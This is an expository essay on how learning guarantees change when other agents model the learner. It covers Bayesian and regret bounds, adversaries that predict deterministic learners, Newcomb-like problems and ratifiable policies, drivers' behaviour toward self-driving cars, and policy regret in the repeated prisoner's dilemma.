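# Learning when other agents model the learner

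## What learning guarantees assume, and how being modelled breaks them

Much of learning theory consists of guarantees, which are proofs that a given method will, after enough data, do nearly as well as some benchmark. Most of these proofs assume that the learner can observe the world without being observed in turn. That assumption suits weather forecasting, since the rain does not depend on the forecast, but it fails for a spam filter because spammers study what gets through and rewrite their messages. It also fails for a trader whose rivals have worked out her strategy, and for a self-driving car whose caution other drivers have come to expect. In the last three cases, another agent has a model of the learner and acts on it. Statisticians, game theorists and AI safety researchers have all asked which guarantees still hold when this happens.

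A small guessing game illustrates most of the important points. In each round, a learner guesses a bit, 0 or 1, and then a screen shows the actual bit. The learner's loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The *environment* is whatever produces the bits. The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing guesses from what it has seen so far, including any probabilities it uses to randomise. Its *hypothesis class* is the set of possible environments it considers. For now, let that be the eight repeating patterns of length three, from 000000… to 111111…, including 101101… among others.

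One common score, *external regret*, is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number that the best single guess, repeated every round, would have made on the same bits. If the screen shows 101101… for 99 rounds, the constant guess 1 is wrong 33 times, so a learner with 40 mistakes has a regret of 7. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) defines regret for the worst sequence of losses an adversary could pick. A method does well by this standard if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, because its average regret per round then goes to zero.

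### The Bayesian guarantee

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight, here 1/8 each, and predicts with the weighted average, called the mixture. The usual score for such predictions is log loss. If the learner gave probability p to the bit that appeared, its loss is −ln p, measured in nats. Suppose the bits follow 101101…. Each of the first three bits rules out half of the remaining patterns, leaving four, then two, then one. The learner therefore gives each of these bits probability 1/2 and incurs a loss of ln 2 each time. It then predicts every later bit with certainty and incurs no further loss, so its total loss is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08 nats.

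The general result takes two lines. Let μ be the true environment, w its prior weight and ξ the mixture. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w·μ(x), so ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every sequence x. Taking logarithms gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w).

The left side is the learner's total log loss, and −ln μ(x) is the total for a predictor that knew the true environment from the start. The learner's excess loss is therefore at most ln(1/w), however long the game lasts. With w = 1/8, the bound is ln 8 (2.08 nats), which is exactly the excess loss in the example. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) derives from this inequality that the learner's probabilities converge to the true ones, rapidly and with probability one.

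Convergence to the truth requires that the truth have some weight in the prior. This assumption is called *realizability*, and an environment outside the hypothesis class is non-realizable. The inequality holds without this assumption, for every hypothesis in the class and on every sequence. Even when the class does not contain the truth, the learner's log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this a relative bounded loss in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. They also note that without realizability, the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities need not be calibrated, and even an estimate of a mean can be arbitrarily bad.

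A learner loses little extra if its class lacks the truth but contains a close neighbour of it. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that if the neighbour's total divergence from the truth (the expected extra log loss from using the neighbour instead) never exceeds a constant c, the bound becomes ln(1/w) + c. No such constant exists if the environment differs from every hypothesis by at least some minimum amount in every round, and an opponent can make this happen.

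### Good predictions and bad actions

A prediction guarantee carries over to actions under two assumptions. In the setting of that same paper, the learner takes the action with the lowest expected loss under the mixture. If the class contains the truth (realizability), the learner's errors beyond those of a fully informed predictor grow no faster than the square root of the informed predictor's own errors. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* gives bounds of this kind and also requires that the distribution of the next symbol not depend on the learner's actions. If either assumption fails, the guarantee may no longer carry over.

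Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, drop only the realizability assumption. They construct a classification problem in which one classifier errs on 20% of cases and infinitely many others err on about 36%. These others are always right on easy cases and no better than a coin flip on hard ones, so in any sample, however large, a few of them will be right throughout by luck. If the prior falls off slowly enough along the list of classifiers, the posterior puts more weight on a lucky classifier than on the good one, and the Bayesian learner keeps erring on close to 36% of cases even with unlimited data. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) adds that most of the posterior stays on some bad model for ever, though which one keeps changing.

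This is consistent with the log-loss bound. A learner that guesses the label it considers more probable incurs at least one bit (ln 2 nats) of log loss for each wrong guess. The good classifier, read as a probability model, incurs about 0.72 bits per case, so the bound allows any long-run error rate up to 72%. The result covers only one common way of turning classifiers into probability models, with particular priors. Grünwald and Langford also show that a different rule, which minimises an explicit bound on the error rate, finds the best classifier from the same data. The data therefore contained enough information to find that classifier, but Bayesian updating on the wrong model failed to use it.

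A learner can act badly even when its hypothesis class contains the truth, if its actions affect what it observes. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, has all computable environments in its hypothesis class and maximises expected reward under the mixture. It learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour but, in general, learns nothing about the consequences of behaviour it never tries. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this to build what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy π, such a prior gives a large weight to an environment that looks normal while the agent follows π and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent stays with π as long as it expects more than a threshold ε from doing so. With ε = 0.1, the agent gives the punishing environment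 a probability of about 91%, so it values any deviation at 0.091 at most. The punishing environment and the normal one produce identical observations while the agent follows π, so this probability never changes.

More exploration helps here. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Demski and Garrabrant note that the optimality proof for this variant also assumes realizability.

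### An opponent that computes the next guess

The bits could instead come from another agent that has a copy of the learner's program. Before each round, this agent would run the program on the history so far to get the learner's next guess, then show the opposite bit. Game theorists call this game matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

If an opponent can predict a deterministic learner, it can make the learner wrong in all T rounds. Exactly one of the two constant guesses is right in each round, so the better of them is wrong in at most T/2 rounds, and the learner's external regret is at least T/2. Hazan uses this argument to prove that no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best expert (an expert is any fixed source of advice, such as a constant guess). The ratio is worse with K options instead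 of two. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that an opponent can give any deterministic algorithm a total loss of T while the best expert's loss is at most T/K. The opponent can work out in advance what a deterministic program will do, so it can write down the whole sequence before the game starts.

Suppose a Bayesian learner in this position has all biased coins as its hypothesis class, with a uniform prior over the bias. After n₁ ones in n rounds, the probability it gives to a 1 is (n₁+1)/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule. It guesses the more probable bit, and guesses 1 in a tie. It first guesses 1, and the opponent shows 0. It now gives 1 a probability of one third and guesses 0, and the opponent shows 1. This restores the tie and the cycle repeats, so the opponent shows 010101… and every guess is wrong. After 100 rounds, the learner has given the observed sequence a probability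 of 50!·50!/101!, by the formula in Hutter's 2006 paper, which is a log loss of about 71.4 nats. The fair coin, the best hypothesis in the class, has a log loss of 69.3 nats. The learner is within 2.1 nats of that, yet it has lost all 100 rounds. Always guessing the same bit would have lost 50 rounds on this sequence.

The learner with eight patterns breaks down sooner. It breaks ties in the same way, sees 0, 0, 0, becomes certain of the pattern 000, and guesses 0. The opponent then shows 1. All eight hypotheses now have probability zero, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

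Randomisation avoids the impossibility result, provided that the opponent cannot see the outcome of the draw. A learner that flips a fair coin for each guess is wrong in half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) allows an adversary that knows everything about the learner's probabilities except the outcome of the current draw. If the adversary knew that outcome too, the impossibility result would apply again.

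Guessing by fair coin has high regret against an easy sequence such as 111111…, so practical methods learn the probabilities. In the randomised weighted majority algorithm, every expert starts with weight 1, each mistake multiplies an expert's weight by 1 − ε, and the learner follows an expert drawn with probability proportional to its weight. The learner becomes less likely to follow bad experts, but the opponent still can't know in advance which expert will be drawn. For a closely related method, *Online Learning* (2019) bounds expected regret by √(2T ln N) over T rounds, with N experts and losses between 0 and 1. With the two constant guesses as experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is a regret of about 118 mistakes, compared with the 5,000 that the opponent can force on any deterministic learner.

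Randomising reduces regret a lot but actual losses only modestly. An opponent that knows the probabilities can always show the bit that the learner is less likely to guess, so the learner still loses at least half the rounds in expectation. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) puts the advantage of randomised over deterministic learners at "just" a factor of 1/2 in mistakes, though only randomised learners can achieve sublinear regret. The benchmark in external regret is also odd, because it holds the opponent's bits fixed. A learner that had guessed 1 in every round would have seen only zeros, so the constant guess does well only on a sequence it would never have faced.

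### Why the opponent is missing from the class

Three separate features can put an agent that models the learner outside the learner's hypothesis class.

The most obvious problem is size. A learner has to run its hypotheses, or at least compute with them, so each one must be simpler than the learner as a whole. An agent that simulates the learner is at least as complex as the learner, so it can't be one of those hypotheses. As the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the agent "is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". The weather may be too complex for the learner to model as well, but an agent that simulates the learner can also search for the learner's errors.

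An environment is *policy-dependent* when an agent in it responds to the learner's policy as well as its actions, and even a very simple agent can do this. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of human drivers who anticipate an autonomous car's style and users who adapt to a recommendation system's known behaviour. An ordinary hypothesis takes the actions so far as input and returns probabilities for the next observation. Suppose two learners have taken the same actions so far, one by following a fixed rule and the other by flipping coins. An agent that reads policies can treat them differently from the next round on, but an ordinary hypothesis must give both learners the same probabilities.

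Finally, the other agent may change because the learner learns. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road to disprove it, so each improvement to the map changes the road. A class of stationary environments, such as the biased coins above, cannot contain such a process, even if the agent follows a simple rule, such as tallying past guesses.

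Enlarging the class looks like the natural remedy, and it weakens the statistical guarantee only slightly. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) restates the randomised expert bound as order √(T log N) for any set of N experts. With the explicit constant given above, the bound for 10,000 rounds is about 204 with eight experts and about 526 with a million.

Changing the hypothesis class changes the learner's guesses, and so changes the sequence the opponent produces. Suppose we add "alternates, starting with 0" to the coin learner's hypotheses, since that is what the screen showed last time. The learner now leans towards 0 in the first round, guesses 0, sees 1, and has to discard the new hypothesis. More generally, if a class did contain the sequence the opponent will produce, with weight w, the Bayesian bound would limit the learner's total log loss to ln(1/w). Each wrong guess adds at least ln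 2 nats to that loss, so the learner could guess wrong at most log₂(1/w) times, or three times for w = 1/8. But the opponent makes every guess wrong. Hence no class, of any size, gives positive weight to the sequence that defeats the deterministic learner built on it.

AIXI enlarges its hypothesis class to include all computable environments, but it has to be uncomputable to do so, and the class therefore excludes other agents like AIXI. A large class also doesn't protect against a bad prior, since Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent has a bad prior over the full universal class. Demski and Garrabrant note that realizability may be unrealistic in ordinary machine learning but can usually be assumed without contradiction, and that among players who predict one another the assumption can contradict itself. Game theorists who study Bayesian players call their version of this assumption a grain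 of truth.

### What the other agent sees, remembers and wants

How much a learner can still achieve depends on the agent it faces, and three properties of that agent do most of the work.

The first is what the adversary sees. It may have the learner's source code, the probabilities of the next action, the random draw, or only the actions already taken. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses the standard terms for part of this range. An oblivious adversary fixes the losses regardless of the learner's earlier choices, while an adaptive one lets them depend on those choices. As the guessing game shows, an oblivious adversary can still do harm, because if it knows a deterministic learner's program in advance, it can predict the learner's choices without observing them.

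The other agent's memory determines how long the learner's choice keeps affecting play. If the other agent reacts only to the previous round, the learner can try an action, see the result and recover one round later. If it never forgets, a single experiment can lower the learner's payoff for the rest of the game, and the learner may have to behave consistently for a long time before it finds out what payoff consistency would bring.

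The effect of being modelled also depends on the other agent's goal. Matching pennies is the hostile extreme, because the other agent wants the learner to guess wrong. Suppose the other agent still uses its copy of the program to simulate the learner before each round, but now tries to show the bit that the learner is about to guess. A deterministic learner then makes no mistakes, and the hidden coin that helped it against the hostile agent makes it wrong half the time. Most agents that model a learner fall between these extremes. A spammer wants the message delivered and doesn't care about the filter's error rate as such, and a forecaster paid for accuracy has no stake in how well the learner does.

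## A predictor that knows the learner's policy

A predictor that aims only to be accurate can still change what the learner should do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, or left it empty if he expected her to take both. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both gets her $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. Yet when he predicts correctly, players who take only the opaque box leave with $1,000,000, and players who take both leave with $1,000.

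In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) adapted Newcomb's problem for a learner that plays many rounds. In most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the player cannot randomise in a way that the predictor fails to foresee. The expected reward depends only on the act, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from rewards by trial and error, can handle the problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified algorithms arrived at the "maximum expected utility solution", which in Newcomb's problem usually means taking one box. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the learner's policy, including the probability of each act, but not which act will be drawn. They consider this more realistic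 for AI systems, which can randomise, at least in practice, while anyone who has the source code may be able to work out the probabilities.

### When rewards depend on the policy

A *Markov decision process*, the usual model in reinforcement learning, gives the probabilities of the next state and the reward for each state and action. Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process*, a formal model of a policy-dependent environment, by adding the learner's policy π as an input to the transition function T(s, a, π) and the reward function R(s, a, s′, π). The definition does not require other agents to respond sensibly to the policy, so in that respect it is broader than a game in which the other player always gives the best response. Bell and colleagues think this breadth suits modelling human drivers, most of whom probably do not reason rationally about rare events such as crashes.

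Their Newcomb's problem has a single state and smaller prizes. Let p be the probability that the learner one-boxes, meaning that it takes only the opaque box. The opaque box holds 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box always holds 5. One-boxing is then worth 10p on average and two-boxing 5 + 10p. The policy as a whole is worth

p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

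| p | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The best policy is to one-box every time, for an average of 10, but two-boxing looks better by 5 in every row. When the learner raises p, it one-boxes more often, which lowers its average payoff by 5 per unit of p. The predictor also fills the opaque box more often, which raises the payoff by 10 per unit. The net effect is a gain of 5 per unit, the slope of 5 + 5p, but a learner that compares actions as if the environment were fixed accounts for only the 5-point loss.

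Bell and colleagues study learners of this kind, which they call value-based. Such a learner keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the reward to expect from each action in each state. After each round, it moves the Q-value of the action it took partway towards the reward it received. It chooses actions by a rule such as *ε-greedy*, which takes the action with the highest Q-value except in a small fraction ε of rounds, or *softmax*, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's Q-value and T is a "temperature". As the temperature falls, softmax chooses the action with the highest Q-value more often.

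Suppose a softmax learner one-boxes 90% of the time for long enough that its estimates become accurate. The estimates will be about 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, so it shifts towards two-boxing. They fall to 5 and 10 at p = 0.5, and to 1 and 6 at p = 0.1, but the gap between them stays at 5. At a temperature of 1, this gap leaves p at about 0.7%. As the temperature falls further, p approaches zero and the learner's income approaches 5 per round.

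### Ratifiable policies

A policy is *ratifiable* if, given that the learner is following it, every action the learner takes is the best available. Always two-boxing is ratifiable because, when p = 0, two-boxing yields 5 and one-boxing yields 0. No other policy in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable.

Bell and colleagues' central theorem is that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, at least in the states that the learner visits infinitely often. The proof starts by supposing that the policy converges, in which case the learner's estimates approach the true action values under that policy. If the policy still gave weight to an inferior action, the learner would eventually shift away from it, so the policy would not have converged.

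This argument requires the learner to be greedy in the limit, meaning that it eventually almost always takes an action with a nearly maximal estimate. Its estimates must become accurate whenever its policy converges. Bell and colleagues show that the common update rules Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA meet this accuracy condition if the learner keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, tries every action infinitely often, and uses suitable learning rates. The process must also be *continuous*, meaning that a small change in the policy makes only a small change in transitions and rewards.

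A learner that stops exploring has accurate estimates only for the actions it keeps taking. This implies only that those actions have equal value, a condition called weak ratifiability. Any deterministic policy, including one-boxing, meets this condition trivially. A learner that happened to one-box early and then stopped experimenting could earn 10 per round indefinitely. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent did badly because it never tried anything else, but in Newcomb's problem continued experimenting can lead the learner away from its best policy.

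Weak ratifiability can exclude the best policy too. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, both actions carry a penalty of 100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of the first action, and the first action also gives a bonus of 1. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505 and yields about 0.5 per round. Since the first action always yields 1 more than the second, the learner cannot settle on any mixture. If it keeps exploring and settles at all, it settles on always taking the first action, where the penalty is 25 and each round yields −24.

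In other settings, ratifiability coincides with familiar solutions. In a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the policy, only a maximin strategy can be ratifiable. If the other player in a symmetric game follows the same policy as the learner, the ratifiable policies are those that form a Nash equilibrium with themselves (neither player gains by changing alone). There may be several such policies. For example, suppose two such players receive 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. The ratifiable policies are then always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability one third. A learner can therefore settle on always choosing b and receive 1, even though always choosing a would give it 2.

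Every continuous process has at least one ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues show this using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. If the map from each policy to its set of best responses is suitably continuous, the theorem guarantees that some policy is among its own best responses. Continuity is plausible if the predictor runs the learner's program many times to estimate its probabilities. If the predictor's behavior instead changes abruptly at a threshold, there may be no ratifiable policy, as a second old problem from decision theory illustrates.

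### Learners that never settle

In *Death in Damascus*, a man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where he expects to find the man. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death knows the man's policy and picks each city with the same probability as the man does. Surviving is worth 10. If the man stays with probability p, staying is worth 10(1 − p), fleeing is worth 10p, and the policy is worth 20p(1 − p). The best policy is an even coin flip, worth 5, and it is also the only ratifiable one. If Death instead always went to Damascus when p was at least ½ and to Aleppo otherwise, the city Death had not chosen would be better at every value of p, and no policy would be ratifiable.

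An ε-greedy learner whose exploration rate falls to zero cannot converge here if it explores infinitely often, because it is always nearly certain to pick one city, so its policy never approaches an even split. Even if it spends half its nights in each city, with ε = 0.01 Death finds it almost every time, and the learner earns about 0.2 per round. It has the same problem as the deterministic guesser in matching pennies.

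A softmax learner can mix evenly, but Bell and colleagues built the *Repellor Problem* to show that it may still not settle on an even split when that is the only ratifiable policy. The problem has three actions in a circle. Each action's expected reward is the probability of the next action in the circle, plus a bonus that applies only while all three probabilities are at least ¼. The bonus equals 8,788 times the action's own probability times the product of the three amounts by which the probabilities exceed ¼. Near the even split, the bonus drives the learner away from it. If the probabilities are 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, the expected rewards are about 2.03, 1.84 and 1.88, so the learner shifts further towards the action it already favours. At 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, there is no bonus, and the third action has an expected reward of 0.6, against 0.2 for the others. The learner then shifts towards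 the third action, which gives the second the highest expected reward, and so on round the circle.

Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely never converges in this problem if the learner explores infinitely often and uses the same learning rate for every action. They also require that small differences between the learner's estimates eventually produce disproportionately large differences between its action probabilities, as happens with softmax when the temperature goes to zero. The rewards have some randomness, so that two estimates never tie exactly.

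Simulations by Bell and colleagues give a less bleak picture of softmax. They changed Death in Damascus so that dying in Aleppo pays 5. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is then to go to Aleppo with probability two thirds. They set the temperature in round n to n^(−α), ran at least 20,000 simulations for each value of α, and counted a run as successful if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. Learners that cooled slowly enough converged reliably, and the success rate had a kink at α = 0.5. Results were worse in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the learner's own probabilities. Five softmax runs did not appear to settle, and five ε-greedy runs cycled between the three moves, with each cycle longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither learner can converge in this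 game but could not prove it. A learner that did converge would do poorly anyway, because the only ratifiable policy is the even mixture, which loses 3 per round on average, while always playing rock would draw every round.

Even when the policy keeps changing, the share of rounds spent on each action may settle. If the shares do settle, Bell and colleagues prove that, for one-state problems and nearly deterministic learners such as ε-greedy, all actions with a positive long-run share must be equally rewarding when the learner plays them consistently. If there are several such actions, then while the learner is mostly playing any one of them, some other action must look at least as good, since otherwise the learner would never switch away from it.

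Under these conditions, a learner can do surprisingly well in Newcomb's problem. Take an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 that starts out one-boxing and estimates each action's value by its average reward so far. One-boxing averages 9.9, and its rare trials of two-boxing average 14.9. Once its estimate for two-boxing is higher, the learner switches. The predictor then mostly leaves the opaque box empty, so two-boxing pays about 5.1 on average. A round or two usually pulls the estimate for two-boxing back below 9.9, and the learner returns to one-boxing. It spends only about 1% of its time in the two-boxing phase and earns close to 10 per round. This is consistent with the theorem about ratifiable policies, because the learner's policy never converges. If it had started out two-boxing, its trials of one-boxing would have paid about 0.1 on average, and its earnings would have stayed near 5 per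 round.

### Valuing whole policies

One response is to assign values to policies instead of actions. A learner that tried p = 0 for a while, then p = 1, would see totals of 5 and 10 and choose correctly. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that repeating what has worked before amounts to evidential decision theory, which ranks each choice by the results one would expect after learning that one had made it. Bell and colleagues point to work on networks that predict expected reward as a function of the policy. They accept that this approach avoids, in principle, the failures they describe, but leave open how practical it is. Aryal and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the convergence theorem and test an infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb-like problems.

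One practical obstacle is the number of policies. Two actions and 20 states already give more than a million deterministic ones. Each trial must also last long enough for the other agents to recognise the policy and respond to it. Suppose the learner flips a coin every morning to decide how to behave, and others know only that it flips a coin. They then respond to the coin flip rather than to the behaviour it selects, so the experiment measures action values again. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly and which Bell and colleagues leave for later work, don't automatically avoid this problem. The standard gradient estimate treats rewards as independent of the policy, so in Newcomb's problem it would give a slope of −5 instead of +5.

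Others might deny that there is a failure to repair, since some decision theorists hold that a rational decision must be ratifiable. Bell and colleagues describe this as an open dispute. Supporters of the norm argue that the boxes are already filled when the player chooses. A player who is committed to one-boxing, and knows it, can see that taking both would get her 5 more, so by taking one she acts against her own assessment. Opponents point out that players who follow the norm earn 5, while players who ignore it earn 10. The two sides disagree about whether to evaluate the act, which comes after the prediction, or the policy, to which the predictor responds. For someone designing a learner, evaluating the policy seems better, since the designer settles how the program works before anyone predicts it. On that view, ratifiability describes the policies these learners settle on but doesn't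 recommend them. The ratifiable policy is the best one in Death in Damascus and the worst one in Newcomb's problem.

### Do drivers take advantage of cautious cars?

Bell and colleagues motivate their model with self-driving cars. Suppose a company lets a car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. Careful days will probably have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so careful driving will look better in the experiment. Once thousands of these cars are on the road and everyone knows that they yield, other drivers may cut them off and ignore their right of way. Journeys then take longer than they did in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Careful driving corresponds to two-boxing because it looks better for any fixed set of expectations but makes those expectations worse.

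Early evidence for such bullying came from what people said they would do. In 2016, The Christian Science Monitor's *Human drivers will probably bully self-driving cars* quoted a British participant in one study who expected the cars to stop, so "you're just going to nip round". *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) asked 998 drivers in China and South Korea how likely they were to do eleven aggressive things, such as overtaking on the wrong side. Those who read about an automated car said they were more likely to bully it than others said they were to bully a human driver. A follow-up, *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, showed 956 participants a video of a car braking repeatedly in front of another. They judged this less harshly when the victim was an automated car, but only when the questions drew attention to the victim, according to the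 lead researcher's slides, *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Liu, 2022). The slides also report no difference in how polite drivers intended to be towards automated and human-driven cars, and describe another researcher's survey that found almost no difference in how people negotiate with the two.

Behaviour in an experiment is better evidence than stated intentions. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Cooper, Lee and colleagues had online participants play 20 rounds of a game in which they met a self-driving car at a one-lane bridge. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took. For 18 participants, the car always backed off to avoid a collision, even when it had the right of way. Sixteen of them forced it to back off, and all sixteen did so again. For another 37, the car retaliated for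 any bullying by blocking the bridge for 18 seconds in the next round. Of the 31 who bullied this car, 14 never did so again (p = 0.0016 for the difference between the groups).

This experiment comes close to showing directly that people exploit a policy once they have learned it. Several participants said in the exit survey that they had noticed the car would always reverse. But nobody could get hurt in the game, and participants were paid to hurry. The retaliating car also sounded its horn, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the punishment from that of the warning.

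Drivers on real roads do seem to leave less room for automated cars. Liu's slides describe a field experiment by Soni, Reddy and colleagues with a car that only appeared to be automated. Drivers accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of it than in front of an ordinary car, and pulled in closer after overtaking. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars to compare 706 cases where a human driver cut in ahead of a Waymo with 3,172 where one cut in ahead of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymos and 9.57 metres for human drivers. Among cases with similar speeds, the medians were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

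The difference is statistically solid but hard to interpret as bullying. The most dangerous cut-ins, at under 5 metres, were rarer in front of Waymos (9.1% against 14.4%). The driver cutting in was typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap would usually have been widening. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that Waymos keep longer following distances, which may create the openings, and that drivers may have correctly judged that the car brakes reliably. The recordings also don't follow drivers over time, so they can't show whether anyone changed their behaviour after learning how Waymos drive.

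The predicted loss of safety is hard to find in crash records. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a light. Only one driver of the 78 crashes appears to have hit a Waymo on purpose. When the Waymo contributed to a crash, it was almost always by being too cautious, such as by stopping in a freeway lane. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

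If familiarity eroded the benefit, one might expect the benefit to be smallest where people have lived with the cars longest. Waymo's public service began in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022. Company figures cited by IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute, put its driverless mileage in 2024 at 20.9 million miles in Phoenix and 13.5 million in San Francisco. A study covered in Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) found crash rates 76% below those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the cities differ in many other ways and the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. A proper test would compare the same careful car on the same streets before and after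 other drivers became familiar with it.

Crash records also omit lost time, and the case that caution has a downside is stronger for lost time than for crashes. Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 riders in China for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, and over-cautious driving was among the riders' main complaints. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a driver says she goes first at stop signs even when the Waymo has priority, because she knows it will stop. That is one person's account, and Waymos don't always give way. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes a San Francisco columnist who recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop for him at a crosswalk in one week.

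Waymo has since changed its fleet's policy. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco. People at the company adjusted the whole policy after seeing how cautious cars fared in traffic, so the change resembles the remedy for value-based learners. The change is weaker evidence of exploitation, because Ludwick's reason was that passive cars disrupt traffic, which they would do even if no driver tried to take advantage of them.

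## An opponent that remembers what the learner did

Most drivers can't read a self-driving car's policy. They infer it from how such cars behaved in the past, so they react to that behaviour only after a delay. A learner facing such opponents can misread its early results, because an action may earn a high reward only until the opponents react.

### Tit-for-tat and external regret

The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version where each player receives 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. Suppose also that a player who defects against a cooperator receives 1, and the cooperator receives 0. Defecting then gives a player more in any single round, whatever the other player does. The opponent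 plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

Over 100 rounds, a learner that always cooperates earns 60, while one that always defects earns 20.8 (1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 99). External regret nevertheless ranks the defector higher. The cooperator faced 100 cooperative moves, against which constant defection would have earned 100, so its external regret is 40. This comparison assumes that the opponent would have kept cooperating even if the learner had defected in every round. The defector faced one cooperative move and 99 defections, and no constant action does better against those moves than defecting, so its external regret is zero.

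Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) that a learner can have low external regret because it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that whenever the learner plays a certain action, the opponent gives every action the same high loss in the next round. A learner that keeps playing this action loses heavily, but its external regret stops growing because every other action has the same loss in those rounds.

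### Policy regret

Their replacement, *policy regret*, changes the benchmark. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t, between 0 and 1, when the learner has played actions x₁ to xₜ. The functions fₜ describe how the opponent responds to any history. Relative to a fixed action y, external regret after T rounds is the expected value of

Σ [fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)],

and policy regret is the expected value of

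Σ [fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − fₜ(y, …, y)].

In both cases, y is the action that makes the regret largest. External regret replaces only the current action with y and keeps the history before it. Policy regret also replaces all the learner's earlier actions with y, so it includes how the opponent would have responded. The two are equal if the opponent ignores the past. Against tit-for-tat, with payoffs in place of losses, the defector's policy regret is 60 − 20.8 = 39.2 and the cooperator's is zero.

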